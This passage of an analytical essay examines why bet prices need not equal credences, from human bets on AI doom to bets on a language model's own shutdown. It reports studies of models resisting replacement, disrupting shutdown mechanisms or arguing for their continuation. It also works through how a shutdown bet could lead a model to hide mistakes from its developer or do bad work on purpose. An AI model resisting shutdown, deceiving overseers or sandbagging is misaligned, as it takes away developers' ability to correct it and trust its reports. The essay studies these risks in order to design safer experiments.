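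Lesser disasters can instead push the price of a bet above the probability of the event. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden jump in AI productivity that makes the economy 50 percent larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so that the household's consumption falls by a quarter. (An AI system generated everything in the paper except the preface, in which Chen admits to some errors, so the model is best treated as an illustration.) The marginal utility of a dollar in this model is proportional to consumption raised to the power of −4, so a dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. A household that gave this event a probability of 1 percent would pay about 3 cents for a small ticket that pays a dollar if it happens.

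By the same formula, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to a household that has lost half its consumption and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost nine tenths. At zero consumption its value would be infinite, which makes no sense if consumption is zero because everyone is dead. Chen therefore notes in the preface that consumption after extinction is better left undefined than set to zero. As an imagined disaster gets worse, r can rise steeply and then fall to zero when nobody is left to spend the money.

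Many questions about AI catastrophe cover both extinction and displacement. If extinction accounted for a fraction x of the probability of Chen's event and displacement for the rest, r would be about 3.2 × (1 − x). With x at roughly two thirds, r would equal 1 and a bettor's price would match her credence by coincidence. An observer would need to know her credence in each outcome to recognize this.

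### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, agreed on a bet that avoids the problem of collecting after a catastrophe by paying Yudkowsky in advance. Caplan gave him 100 dollars at once. Yudkowsky must pay back 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth at that point. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under human control to end the world. The obligation passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if the heir inherits more than 200 dollars.

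The pessimist gets his money while he can still spend it, and repays only in a world where money still matters. Let d be the yearly rate at which he discounts money he would have to repay after surviving, and n the number of years. If he values money linearly, the credence at which the bet is neither good nor bad for him is

p = 1 − (1 + d)ⁿ × (amount received now / amount repaid).

With a discount rate of 2 percent, 1.02¹³ is about 1.29, so p is 1 − 1.29 × 0.5, or about 0.35. On these assumptions, Yudkowsky should accept only if he thinks the world has at least a 35 percent chance of ending in the way described. If Caplan discounts at the same rate and trusts Yudkowsky to repay, he should accept if he thinks the chance is lower than that.

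So someone who thought AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone by 2030 should take Caplan's side. If a critic offered these terms, that person would refuse to bet on doom, even though 10 percent is an alarming probability by ordinary standards.

The threshold also depends heavily on the discount rate, falling from 0.5 at 0 percent to 0.06 at 5 percent. It reaches zero at 5.5 percent, because 100 dollars invested at that rate would double in 13 years. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent. He added that he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in that case either.

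Yudkowsky's acceptance doesn't show that his credence was above 0.35. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He therefore asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, to exploit Caplan's luck. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability.

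Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, has since made two larger bets on similar terms. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Vasco Grilo describes giving 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay 20,000 euros, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization of his choice in January 2028. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn 250 dollars. Colbourn must pay him 500 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

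| Bet | Years to repayment | Real interest if the world survives | Break-even credence at 2% | Break-even credence at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 | 5.5% a year | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.7 | 21% a year | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Caplan and Colbourn | just under 4 | 19% a year | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Before the first of these bets, Colbourn said he expected human-level AI within five years and gave it about a 90 percent chance of causing doom. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so his credence in extinction during the period of the bet was slightly below one half. At a discount rate of 2 percent, that credence could just about justify accepting the bet.

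But Colbourn gave other reasons. He wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and he hoped to persuade at least one more person to take the danger seriously. He also considered a donation to PauseAI in 2024 worth far more than twice the same donation in 2028. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the break-even credence falls to zero, and the bet is worthwhile even for someone certain that humanity will survive until 2028. (Part of his reason for valuing early donations so highly was presumably that he thought AI might kill everyone soon, so his fear still matters indirectly.)

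Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million. At his discount rate of 5 percent, he needed a 60 percent chance of receiving the full repayment, and he expected to receive about 90 percent of it. His main worry was therefore whether Colbourn would be willing to pay. Accepting the bet would have made sense even if he had thought extinction thousands of times more likely. He planned to give the money to animal welfare.

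### Why not just borrow?

A pessimist who can borrow at 2 percent a year above inflation should turn down Caplan's bet. After 13 years he would owe about 129 dollars on a 100-dollar loan, but 200 dollars on the bet. Either way, he owes nothing if the world ends. The loan is therefore better for any credence in catastrophe below 1, so refusing the bet is not evidence that he is secretly an optimist.

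The economist Scott Sumner made a related point in a comment on Caplan's announcement, asking whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He thought the bet was just a loan, apart from the publicity. A man who values repayments in 2030 at 65 percent of their face value because he is impatient will accept the same loans as a patient man who thinks there is a 35 percent chance that nobody will be alive to repay them. The loans a person accepts depend only on the product of his patience and the chance he gives to survival, so the bet can't measure his credence separately from his patience.

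Caplan uses the borrowing objection against the pessimists. He has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he says they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Borrowing is a better test of belief than the bet, because borrowing at a fair rate is worthwhile at much lower credences. The test still needs careful interpretation, because the value of extra spending falls as a person spends more.

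Suppose a woman has a fixed sum to spend over two equal periods, one before 2030 and one after, with no interest and no impatience. Her utility in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, and she assigns probability p to extinction between the periods. She maximizes her expected utility by spending a share 1/(2 − p) of the money in the first period. That share is 50 percent if p is 0, 53 percent if p is 0.1, 67 percent if p is 0.5, and 91 percent if p is 0.9. The difference between 50 and 53 percent is too small for others to notice. Caplan's argument therefore has some force against people who claim to be nearly certain of doom soon, and very little against those who give it one chance in ten. Even someone at 0.9 wants some savings, because she will need them if she survives.

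Colbourn's case shows how hard borrowing can be in practice. Critics of his bet with Grilo told him that he could have borrowed the 10,000 euros, given them to PauseAI and repaid about 15,000. He replied that he had no stable income, so he couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow only against his cryptocurrency, at around 10 percent, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15 percent and some risk of losing the collateral. Others suggested investing with borrowed money, but a fall in the market can then force the investor to sell when prices are low. He also thought, probably rightly, that a bank loan would have done much less to publicize his cause.

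Securing repayment causes a further conflict, because the optimist wants to know that the money will be there in 2030 and the pessimist wants to spend it before then. If the pessimist receives 100 dollars and has to lock up 200 as security, he has 100 dollars less to spend before the catastrophe than if he had never bet. Colbourn looked into using his house as security and heard that a court would probably not enforce the contract. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued at more than the sums involved, but he accepted that strangers might not take his word for it. The surer a pessimist is that he will be dead by 2030, the less reason he has to protect his reputation, and the riskier he is to bet with.

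### Backing protective policies

Another suggestion is that pessimists should bet on events that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres or a treaty on advanced AI. They would then win mostly in worlds where they survive to spend the money.

Suppose a woman gives a moratorium a probability of 0.1. She thinks she has an 80 percent chance of surviving if it passes and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. She won't spend the money until after the danger has passed, and a dollar will then be worth the same to her in any world where she is alive. A dollar is therefore worth twice as much to her in expectation if it passes (r = 0.8/0.4 = 2). Her betting odds are 2/9, so she would pay up to about 18 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the moratorium passes. Someone who also gives the moratorium a probability of 0.1 but isn't worried about AI would sell her the ticket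 for anything over 10 cents. If she pays 12 cents, she loses 2 cents per ticket on average, but she increases the average amount of money she will be alive to spend.

Such a purchase is sensible for her, but an observer could learn little from it about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who knew her credence in the moratorium could work out from her price that r, the ratio of her two chances of survival, was 2. But she would pay the same 18 cents if those chances were 8 percent and 4 percent, which would make her death almost certain.

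Some pessimists may also have an r of 1 or less. Critics of the suggestion point out that someone who wants to spend her winnings on reducing the danger has little use for them if an excellent policy has already removed it, or if no policy has any chance of passing. They may be most useful to her when a decent policy passes or narrowly fails. Money might also matter less in a very good future, if AI made most goods abundant. And governments might pass a moratorium only after a series of frightening accidents, so its passage would be a sign of greater danger.

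These bets also raise practical problems. A bettor who puts 100 dollars on a moratorium can't give that money to the campaign for it until the bet pays out. Whoever takes the other side gains a reason to stop the moratorium from passing. If many pessimists bet on the moratorium, the market price would rise above the probability that anyone gave it of passing, making the price less useful as a forecast of what the legislature would do.

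### What interest rates reflect

Buying a long-term bond resembles Caplan's bet. Investors give up money now and get it back, with interest, only if they are around to receive it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that interest rates could therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the world, for better or worse.

They begin with a standard formula for the real interest rate:

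real interest rate = ρ + g/σ.

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives an interest rate of 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent, because people who expected to be much richer would have little reason to save. A risk of extinction raises ρ. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that everyone would die, lenders would want about 2 percentage points more interest. The interest rate therefore rises whether investors expect AI to cause rapid growth or extinction.

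Chow and colleagues support the link to growth with forecasts from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average, although growth explained only a small part of the variation in rates. For the link to mortality, they cite studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. They found much less evidence on how whole populations respond to a shared danger.

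They consider share prices harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, but even harmless AI might not raise their prices much. The successful companies might be private, governments might seize their profits, and higher interest rates would reduce the present value of any remaining profits.

In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within those decades or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. The argument is strongest against claims of a large, near-term risk. A 10 percent risk of extinction, spread evenly over 30 years, adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate. Changes in population, inflation or government borrowing could easily hide an increase that small, so low rates are compatible with a risk of that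 size.

Yudkowsky rejected the argument for a different reason. He agreed that a person who knew the world would end in 2030 should stop saving for retirement, but denied that she could expect to profit by betting on higher interest rates. Traders usually push a price towards the truth because they expect to sell at a profit once everyone else recognizes it, as people came to recognize the pandemic. If AI kills everyone suddenly, others won't recognize the danger in time for those traders to profit. On this view, low interest rates show that investors don't expect most people to become convinced of imminent doom in the next few years, but don't show whether doom is coming. He also doubted that economists could predict how interest rates would respond to something so strange, since few of them foresaw what rates would do during the pandemic.

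One answer is that a trader doesn't need others to agree with her. Betting against bonds is in effect taking a cheap loan, and she profits if the world ends before she has to repay it. This is correct in principle, but she gains only what she can spend before then, and a lender who demands collateral may prevent her from spending the loan. A small group of pessimists who borrow to spend on themselves will soon run out of things to buy or lenders to borrow from. Professional traders could move much more money, but most work for a bonus that depends on prices within a year or so. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems strong for a sudden catastrophe that few people expect, but weaker for a slow one, since people would have time to become afraid.

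Even if markets did price in a catastrophe, an observer could not tell it from a utopia. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, divide extreme outcomes into "doom", in which everyone dies, and "bliss", in which AI makes goods so plentiful that nobody needs savings. A dollar from a bond is worth nothing in either case. The price of a bond that pays one dollar in year h is

price = probability that neither has happened by then × average value of a dollar in that year if neither has happened,

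where the value of a dollar is measured relative to a dollar today. Doom and bliss appear only through the first factor, so only their combined probability affects the price.

Comparing the prices of two assets that pay out in the same year doesn't reveal the probability of doom or bliss. The later version of the paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), shows that the ratio of those prices depends only on worlds where money still has value. If the probability of doom or bliss by 2040 rises from 10 to 20 percent and nothing else changes, every asset that pays only in 2040 loses about 11 percent of its value, so their relative prices stay the same. Prices would change in the same way if investors became more impatient.

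Andrews and Farboodi then looked at how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest version of their model, the average release would have cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points.

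It would be odd if impressive new models had convinced investors that extreme outcomes were less likely, and Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations. Progress in AI might shift wealth towards people who save more of it, which would increase demand for bonds. It might improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Or the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds might expect to become poorer even as the economy grows.

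Caleb Maresca has developed the last idea in detail. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his model rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. He advises caution in using bond yields to infer what markets expect from AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the growth side of the original argument, objecting that economic growth is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if growth brought a stream of new goods worth buying, an extra dollar might stay as valuable as ever and interest rates need not rise.

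Fear of extinction from AI makes investors less willing to hold bonds, which raises yields, but fear of losing their jobs and income to AI makes a safe future dollar more valuable to them, which lowers yields. If investors became equally worried about both, yields might hardly move.

### A language model as the bettor

A language model's r for human extinction may not be zero, because the model might want something that doesn't depend on humans being alive. The size and direction of the distortion depend on the prize. The table assumes that the model wants the prize and believes it will receive it if it wins.

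| Prize for a correct bet on catastrophe | If AI kills everyone | If most people survive a severe disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Points that the model only adds up | Price equals credence | Price equals credence |
| A donation to a charity that helps people | Price near zero | Price probably above credence, since people need more help |
| Computing time for the model's own use | Could go either way | Price above credence if computing time becomes scarce |
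| Public credit for a correct forecast | Price near zero | Could go either way |

Computing time is the hardest case. If the model expected AI systems to keep running after human extinction, it might value computing time as much as before. If it expected them to control every data centre, extra computing time might be nearly worthless to it. If it expected the machines to stop soon after the people maintaining them died, r would again be close to zero. The model may also doubt that anyone would be left to honour the promise, which lowers its price for the bet, as a small r does.

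A donation to charity is the most natural prize to offer today's models, but it can mislead the experimenter. A model that sincerely wanted to help people would price a ticket on extinction near zero, however likely it thought extinction was, because the money would help no one if it were paid. The experimenter might take the low price as a sign that the model considered AI safe. A model that did not care about the charity and multiplied dollars by probabilities would give a price equal to its credence and look more pessimistic.

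Caplan's remedy for people could also work for models. An experimenter could give 100 dollars now to a charity the model favours and, in return, cancel a larger donation he would otherwise make in 2030. The borrowing objection mostly doesn't apply, since a model usually can't get better terms from a bank. But the model may still prefer early donations for other reasons, and the experimenter can't tell from its choices alone how much they reflect this preference and how much they reflect the model's credence in extinction.

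Stated assumptions could separate a model's credence in extinction from its preference for earlier donations, if the model acts on them. Suppose the experimenter tells the model to assume that humanity will certainly survive until 2030, and finds that it is indifferent between 100 dollars donated now and 110 donated then. Without that assumption, it is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 125 in 2030. If extinction is the only reason for the difference, the model's credence that humanity will survive is 110/125 = 0.88, and its credence in extinction is 0.12. If the model ignored the stated assumption, the 2030 amount would be 125 dollars both times, and the experimenter would wrongly infer a credence in extinction of zero.

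No published experiment seems to have offered a language model a bet on an AI catastrophe, but researchers have asked models directly how likely one is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' estimates of the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. Giving the models more room to reason barely changed their estimates but made them less certain, mostly in the direction of higher risk.

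The 241 models may not have reached their similar answers independently, because they learn from overlapping collections of text and 10 percent was already a well-known figure. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher who answered gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The models may be repeating that estimate. Their answers cover disempowerment as well as extinction, and people who had lost control of the future might still be able to spend money.

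The number may also depend on how someone asks. The software company Opper informally polled five models in its *AI Roundtable Poll*. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 chose a range of 26 to 50 percent for the risk of catastrophe, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast gave more optimistic answers. Five models are too few to support a general conclusion, but three of them chose a range far above 10 percent, so 10 percent should not be treated as the settled opinion of language models.

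For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a stated probability was a good guide to the model's decisions about patients and games. Nobody knows whether this holds for AI catastrophe, where developers have an obvious interest in what their models say. The bets people have made so far would be of little use for checking. Suppose a model states a 10 percent chance of extinction but acts on a credence of 30 percent. It would pay nothing for an ordinary ticket on extinction that paid in donations to people, and at a discount rate of 2 percent it would turn down the terms that Caplan offered Yudkowsky. A model that acted on a credence of 10 percent would do the same. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to vary the size of the later donation in a bet like Caplan's until the model's choice changed.

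## Bets on a model's own shutdown

People bet on their own deaths when they buy life insurance or an annuity. A life insurance policy pays if the buyer dies within a certain time. An annuity is the opposite bet, in which the buyer pays a sum and receives an income for life, so she gains if she lives longer than the seller expected. A life insurance payout, unlike one from a ticket on human extinction, goes to people who are still alive to spend it, so the policy's value to the buyer depends on how much she cares about them.

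### Life insurance and annuities

Suppose three women each give themselves a 20 percent chance of dying within ten years, and an insurer sells small tickets that pay a dollar if the buyer dies in that time. The first woman has young children who live on her income, so she values a dollar that reaches them after her death twice as much as a dollar if she lives. Her r is 2, and she would pay up to 33 cents. The second cares as much about a dollar left to her nephews as about one of her own, and would pay up to 20 cents. The third has nobody to leave money to and would pay nothing. Ignoring interest, she would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if she is alive in ten years. An observer who took these prices for credences would wrongly conclude that the first woman gives herself a 33 percent chance of dying and the third gives herself none.

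Most retirees do not buy annuities, although they don't know how long they will live. This need not mean that they expect to die soon. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, finds that retirees' saving and insurance choices fit badly with models in which people care only about their own consumption, but fit well if bequests are a luxury good, meaning that people spend a larger share of their money on them as they get richer. If someone keeps her savings in case she lives to 100 but dies at 75, her heirs get the money. Lockwood concludes that the wish to leave bequests significantly reduces purchases of annuities.

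If bequests are a luxury good, r for death rises with wealth. Suppose a retired woman with logarithmic utility values a dollar left to her children as much as she would value a dollar of her own if she lived on $60,000 a year. If she actually lives on $30,000, her own dollars are worth twice as much to her as dollars left to her children, and r is 1/2. If she lives on $60,000, r is 1. With a credence of 0.2 in dying, she would price the ticket at 11 cents if she lives on $30,000 and 20 cents if she lives on $60,000. Economists don't agree on how strong the bequest motive is, and some find that most bequests are accidental.

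Philip Cook and Daniel Graham worked out how such preferences affect the demand for insurance. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, treat a person's life as one of many "irreplaceable" goods, along with good health, family snapshots and the family pet. No market sells anything that the owner would accept as equivalent. They define the *ransom*, R(W), as the most that a person with wealth W would pay to avoid losing the good:

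U_lost(W) = U_kept(W − R(W)).

Her demand for insurance depends on how the ransom changes as she gets richer. Suppose a woman with 100 dollars and logarithmic utility would pay 20 of them to save her dog. Differentiating the equation gives

r = (1 − R′) × 100/80 = 1.25 × (1 − R′),

where R′ is how much the ransom rises with each extra dollar of wealth. If she would pay 20 dollars however rich she was, R′ is 0 and r is 1.25, so at fair odds she insures the dog. If she would always pay a fifth of her wealth, R′ is 0.2 and r is 1, so she doesn't bet. If R′ is 0.4, r is 0.75 and she bets on the dog's survival.

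She would pay the same 20 dollars in all three cases. Similarly, an experimenter who learns a model's ransom, the amount it would give up to avoid a shutdown, still doesn't know whether r is above or below 1.

Cook and Graham think that for most irreplaceable goods the ransom rises with wealth. They show that a risk-averse person will then buy less than full insurance even at fair odds, and may choose an annuity over life insurance. In a footnote they apply this to sports fans, whose bets on their own team need not reflect what they think of its chances.

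### Which event counts as shutdown

A language model can stop running in several ways, and a prize can reach something it values after some of them but not others.

The mildest case is the end of a conversation. Every conversation ends, so a bet would have to be about when, such as whether it will end within ten messages. A donation to charity does as much good either way, so r for donations should be about 1. Extra computing time that the model could use only within the conversation would be worthless after it ends, so its r would be 0. An experimenter could also stage this event as a real lottery, because it is harmless enough.

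A developer may also withdraw a model from service without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights (the numbers, set by training, that define a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In *Model deprecations*, it says it hopes to make past models publicly available again. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model, so a ticket on its retirement would have paid out while it was still answering questions.

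A model that is withdrawn is often replaced by a successor. Suppose the prize is an hour of consultation on how the developer trains the next model. If there is no next model, the hour is worthless, so r is infinite. The model would trade up to a full hour of consultation for a ticket that gives it an hour if it has a successor, however unlikely it thought a successor was. This is the reverse of the election expert's case.

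The developer could also delete the weights. A donation could still reach the model's charity, but the prize could not be a preserved copy of the model, because then the deletion would not have happened. Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does, and a company that no longer exists can't make donations, so somebody else would have to hold the money.

The table gives rough values of r, assuming that the model wants the prize and expects to receive it.

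| Event | Donation to a charity | Computing time for this model | A say in training the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation ends | About 1 | 0 if only usable in this conversation | About 1 |
| The developer withdraws the model | About 1, or higher | Low, unless the developer runs it again | Above 1 if withdrawal makes a successor likelier |
| A successor replaces it | About 1, or higher | Low, unless the developer runs it again | Infinite |
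| The developer deletes the weights | About 1 if a third party holds the money | 0 | Low, unless the developer consults it beforehand |

The value for donations could exceed 1 for the same reason that parents buy life insurance. A model that wants to help people may think a donation matters more after it is shut down, because it can no longer help them itself. This reason would not apply if its successor would do the work equally well.

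These values also depend on what a model treats as itself. If it cares only about the present conversation, its withdrawal next year doesn't matter to it. If it cares about a character or a set of values that later models will share, it may lose very little by being replaced.

### Choosing between itself and a better model

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace the AI system it was using with a candidate that scored higher on standard tests. Each model made the same decision in two roles, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. Across 1,000 scenarios, the candidate scored up to 5 percentage points higher, and about 2 points higher on average. The researchers didn't ask models directly whether they want to survive, since training may have taught them to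 deny it.

Keeping the old system can be sensible when an upgrade offers so small a gain, but the answer shouldn't depend on whether the model is the old system or the new one. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model kept the old system when it was the old system and chose the new one when it was the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios. The rate was 77.7 percent for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that reversed themselves tended to cite switching costs when they were the old system and dismiss them when they were the new one.

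A model could get a high score without minding replacement if it argued for whichever side the prompt assigned it. Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the same scenarios as outside arbiters. Models' choices as the candidate generally agreed with their choices as arbiter, but the most biased models' choices as the deployed system did not. They take this as a sign that the bias comes from resisting replacement. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the candidate was always the better system, so a model that only argued for its assigned side would still often agree with a fair judge when playing the candidate.

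The wording also affected the rate. For Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open model, describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate from 76.6 to 67.9 percent in the ordinary version and from 33.2 to 16.7 percent in the version that reasons before answering. That could mean the model objects less to a successor that resembles it. But the 33.2 percent figure had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, so the reasoning version's drop may be partly noise. Telling the reasoning version it was in an evaluation lowered its rate almost as much, to 19.7 percent.

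When models judged real systems identified by name, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores, so its near-perfect consistency may come from excessive deference instead of careful weighing.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests in which some frontier models disrupted a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Migliarini and colleagues mention a similar report from 2025, along with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda's objection that the models may merely have faced conflicting instructions. The steering paper had a small model choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios, and it warns that choosing to keep running doesn't demonstrate a motive.

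None of these experiments varied a prize, so none of them measured r.

### What models say about their retirement

In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the test left it no ethical option. In interviews with Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement. Claude Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with retiring, but hoped that its "spark" would endure in later models.

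Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports on automated interviews that covered 41 questions about the model's circumstances, including its eventual deprecation, with about 25 interviews per question. The model rated its circumstances 4.66 on average, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is highly positive. Its stronger opinions mostly concerned being consulted and protected, and motives of self-preservation were "largely absent". In longer interviews with a researcher, it volunteered that it did not care about reaching the end of its context window, the limit on how much text it can handle in one conversation.

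The choices reported in the same document are more useful for designing a bet. Anthropic had the model choose between a change in its own circumstances and better help for users. Opus 5 chose the change in 41 percent of these trades, against 14 to 39 percent for other Claude models. It chose to let a user receive a worse answer in exchange for input into its successor's development 37 percentage points more often than they did. Claude models generally ranked being informed and consulted above options concerning their own continuity.

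Opus 5 seems willing to give up other things for a say in its successor's training. No one has shown this about points. Unfortunately, a say in training is also the prize whose value depends most on whether there is a successor. In 68 percent of the responses that chose a change in its circumstances, the model reasoned that the change would benefit users. Without those responses, the 41 percent falls to 26.

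Training could have produced these answers. In 74.1 percent of responses, Opus 5 raised the possibility that it was positive only because of its training. Anthropic considers the concern valid but doesn't treat these remarks as evidence, since the training data may contain more discussion of the problem. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz complained that an earlier model answered questions about its welfare as if it had learned how to answer them.

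More direct evidence comes from versions of Opus 5 that Anthropic saved and interviewed during development. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model overwhelmingly said that its continued existence should depend less on its economic viability. The finished model called its economic and legal position precarious but not unjust. The early version's answers were more varied and sometimes incoherent, so they are not better evidence of the model's real opinion.

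Training can also push a model in the other direction, toward self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on single questions and answers. One example trains the model to answer "Are you alive?" by saying that it is not biologically alive and then explaining why its continued operation matters. In longer conversations, the trained model argued against its own replacement. Playing a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, it scored 8 out of 10 for self-preserving behaviour.

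### A bet that changes what happens

Cook and Graham's analysis applies only if the owner cannot affect the chance of a loss. A model that can use tools, write code or persuade people may well be able to affect whether its developer shuts it down. If it can, a bet on shutdown gives it a new reason to influence that decision.

Suppose a model minds shutdown as much as losing a 100-dollar donation, and that its r for donations is 1. It thinks shutdown has a 20 percent chance. It could reduce that to 5 percent by hiding a serious mistake from its developer, but it dislikes deceiving people as much as losing 30 dollars. It therefore hides the mistake only if the benefit of doing so is worth more than 30 dollars to it.

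| Donation at stake | Gain from hiding the mistake | Hides it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | No |
| 200 dollars if it keeps running | 0.15 × (100 + 200) = 45 | Yes |
| 100 dollars if it shuts down | 0.15 × (100 − 100) = 0 | No |
| 200 dollars if it shuts down | 0.15 × (100 − 200) = −15 | No |

A bet on its own continued operation can give a model a reason to deceive, and a large enough bet on shutdown can give it a reason to do bad work. If a model values continued operation at 100 dollars, a bet that pays 100 dollars on shutdown fully insures it in Cook and Graham's sense, and it has no preference between the outcomes. If the bet pays 200 dollars, the model would rather be shut down. If it could then raise the chance of shutdown from 20 to 90 percent by deliberately doing bad work, its expected gain would be worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 dollars.

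A model allowed to choose its side of the bet may not choose insurance, which pays if it is shut down. If the prize were computing time and r were 1/2, the model would bet on its own survival at fair odds, which would encourage it to resist shutdown.

The bet also changes the credence it is meant to measure. Once the model holds the 200-dollar ticket on continued operation and plans to hide its mistake, it assigns a probability of 0.95 to its survival. If the experimenter now asks it to price another small ticket, it will answer 0.95, and he will infer a 5 percent credence in shutdown. That is accurate for a model that holds the first ticket, but the developer wanted to know the credence of a model without it.

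Small stakes help because a one-dollar ticket on continued operation raises the gain from hiding the mistake only from 15 dollars to 15.15. But a model runs in many conversations at once. If an experimenter offered the same ticket in 200 of them, and every copy cared about the total donated, the model would have as much reason to hide the mistake as with a single 200-dollar ticket.

A better precaution is to bet on decisions the developer has already made but not announced, such as a retirement date in a sealed file. If the date is final, the model can't change it, so the bet gives the model no reason to behave differently. The value of the prize may still depend on what the developer decided, and r still has to be obtained from another source.

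A large bet could also weaken a model's reasons for accepting shutdown. The steering paper refers to the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model in which an agent decides whether to let a human switch it off. An agent that is unsure what the human wants has some reason to allow it, because the human's decision is evidence of what the human wants. A prize for staying on gives the agent a reason to keep running whether or not the human is right to switch it off.

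### Asking for a forecast instead

If an experimenter asks a model how likely it is to be shut down, he adds no prize that depends on the answer. Asking therefore creates much less of an incentive than offering a bet, but he also has less reason to think the model would act on the probability it states.

Scoring the forecast brings the incentive back. Suppose the model gives a 20 percent chance of shutdown and loses points equal to the squared error. It loses 0.04 points if it keeps running and 0.64 if it is shut down, so avoiding shutdown saves it 0.60 points. If it gives shutdown a probability of q, it loses (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q more points when it is shut down than when it keeps running. A model that cared about its score would therefore have a reason to bring about whichever outcome it called more likely, unless its forecast was exactly 50 percent.

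An unscored forecast can also have effects if developers read it. Anthropic gave Opus 3 a place to publish essays after the model asked in its retirement interviews for a way to share its thoughts. A model that expects people to act on its answers might exaggerate the chance of shutdown to win sympathy, or understate it to seem untroubled.

The experimenter could instead ask a model about the retirement of a similar model, whose fate it has less reason to care about and less power to change. If its forecasts were accurate for other models but consistently too low for itself, that would suggest that its stake in its own retirement was distorting its forecasts. Even this comparison isn't entirely clean, because models may also care what happens to each other. The steering paper cites work by Potter and colleagues (2026) on cases in which models acted to preserve another model.

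## Bets on harmful or hoped-for events

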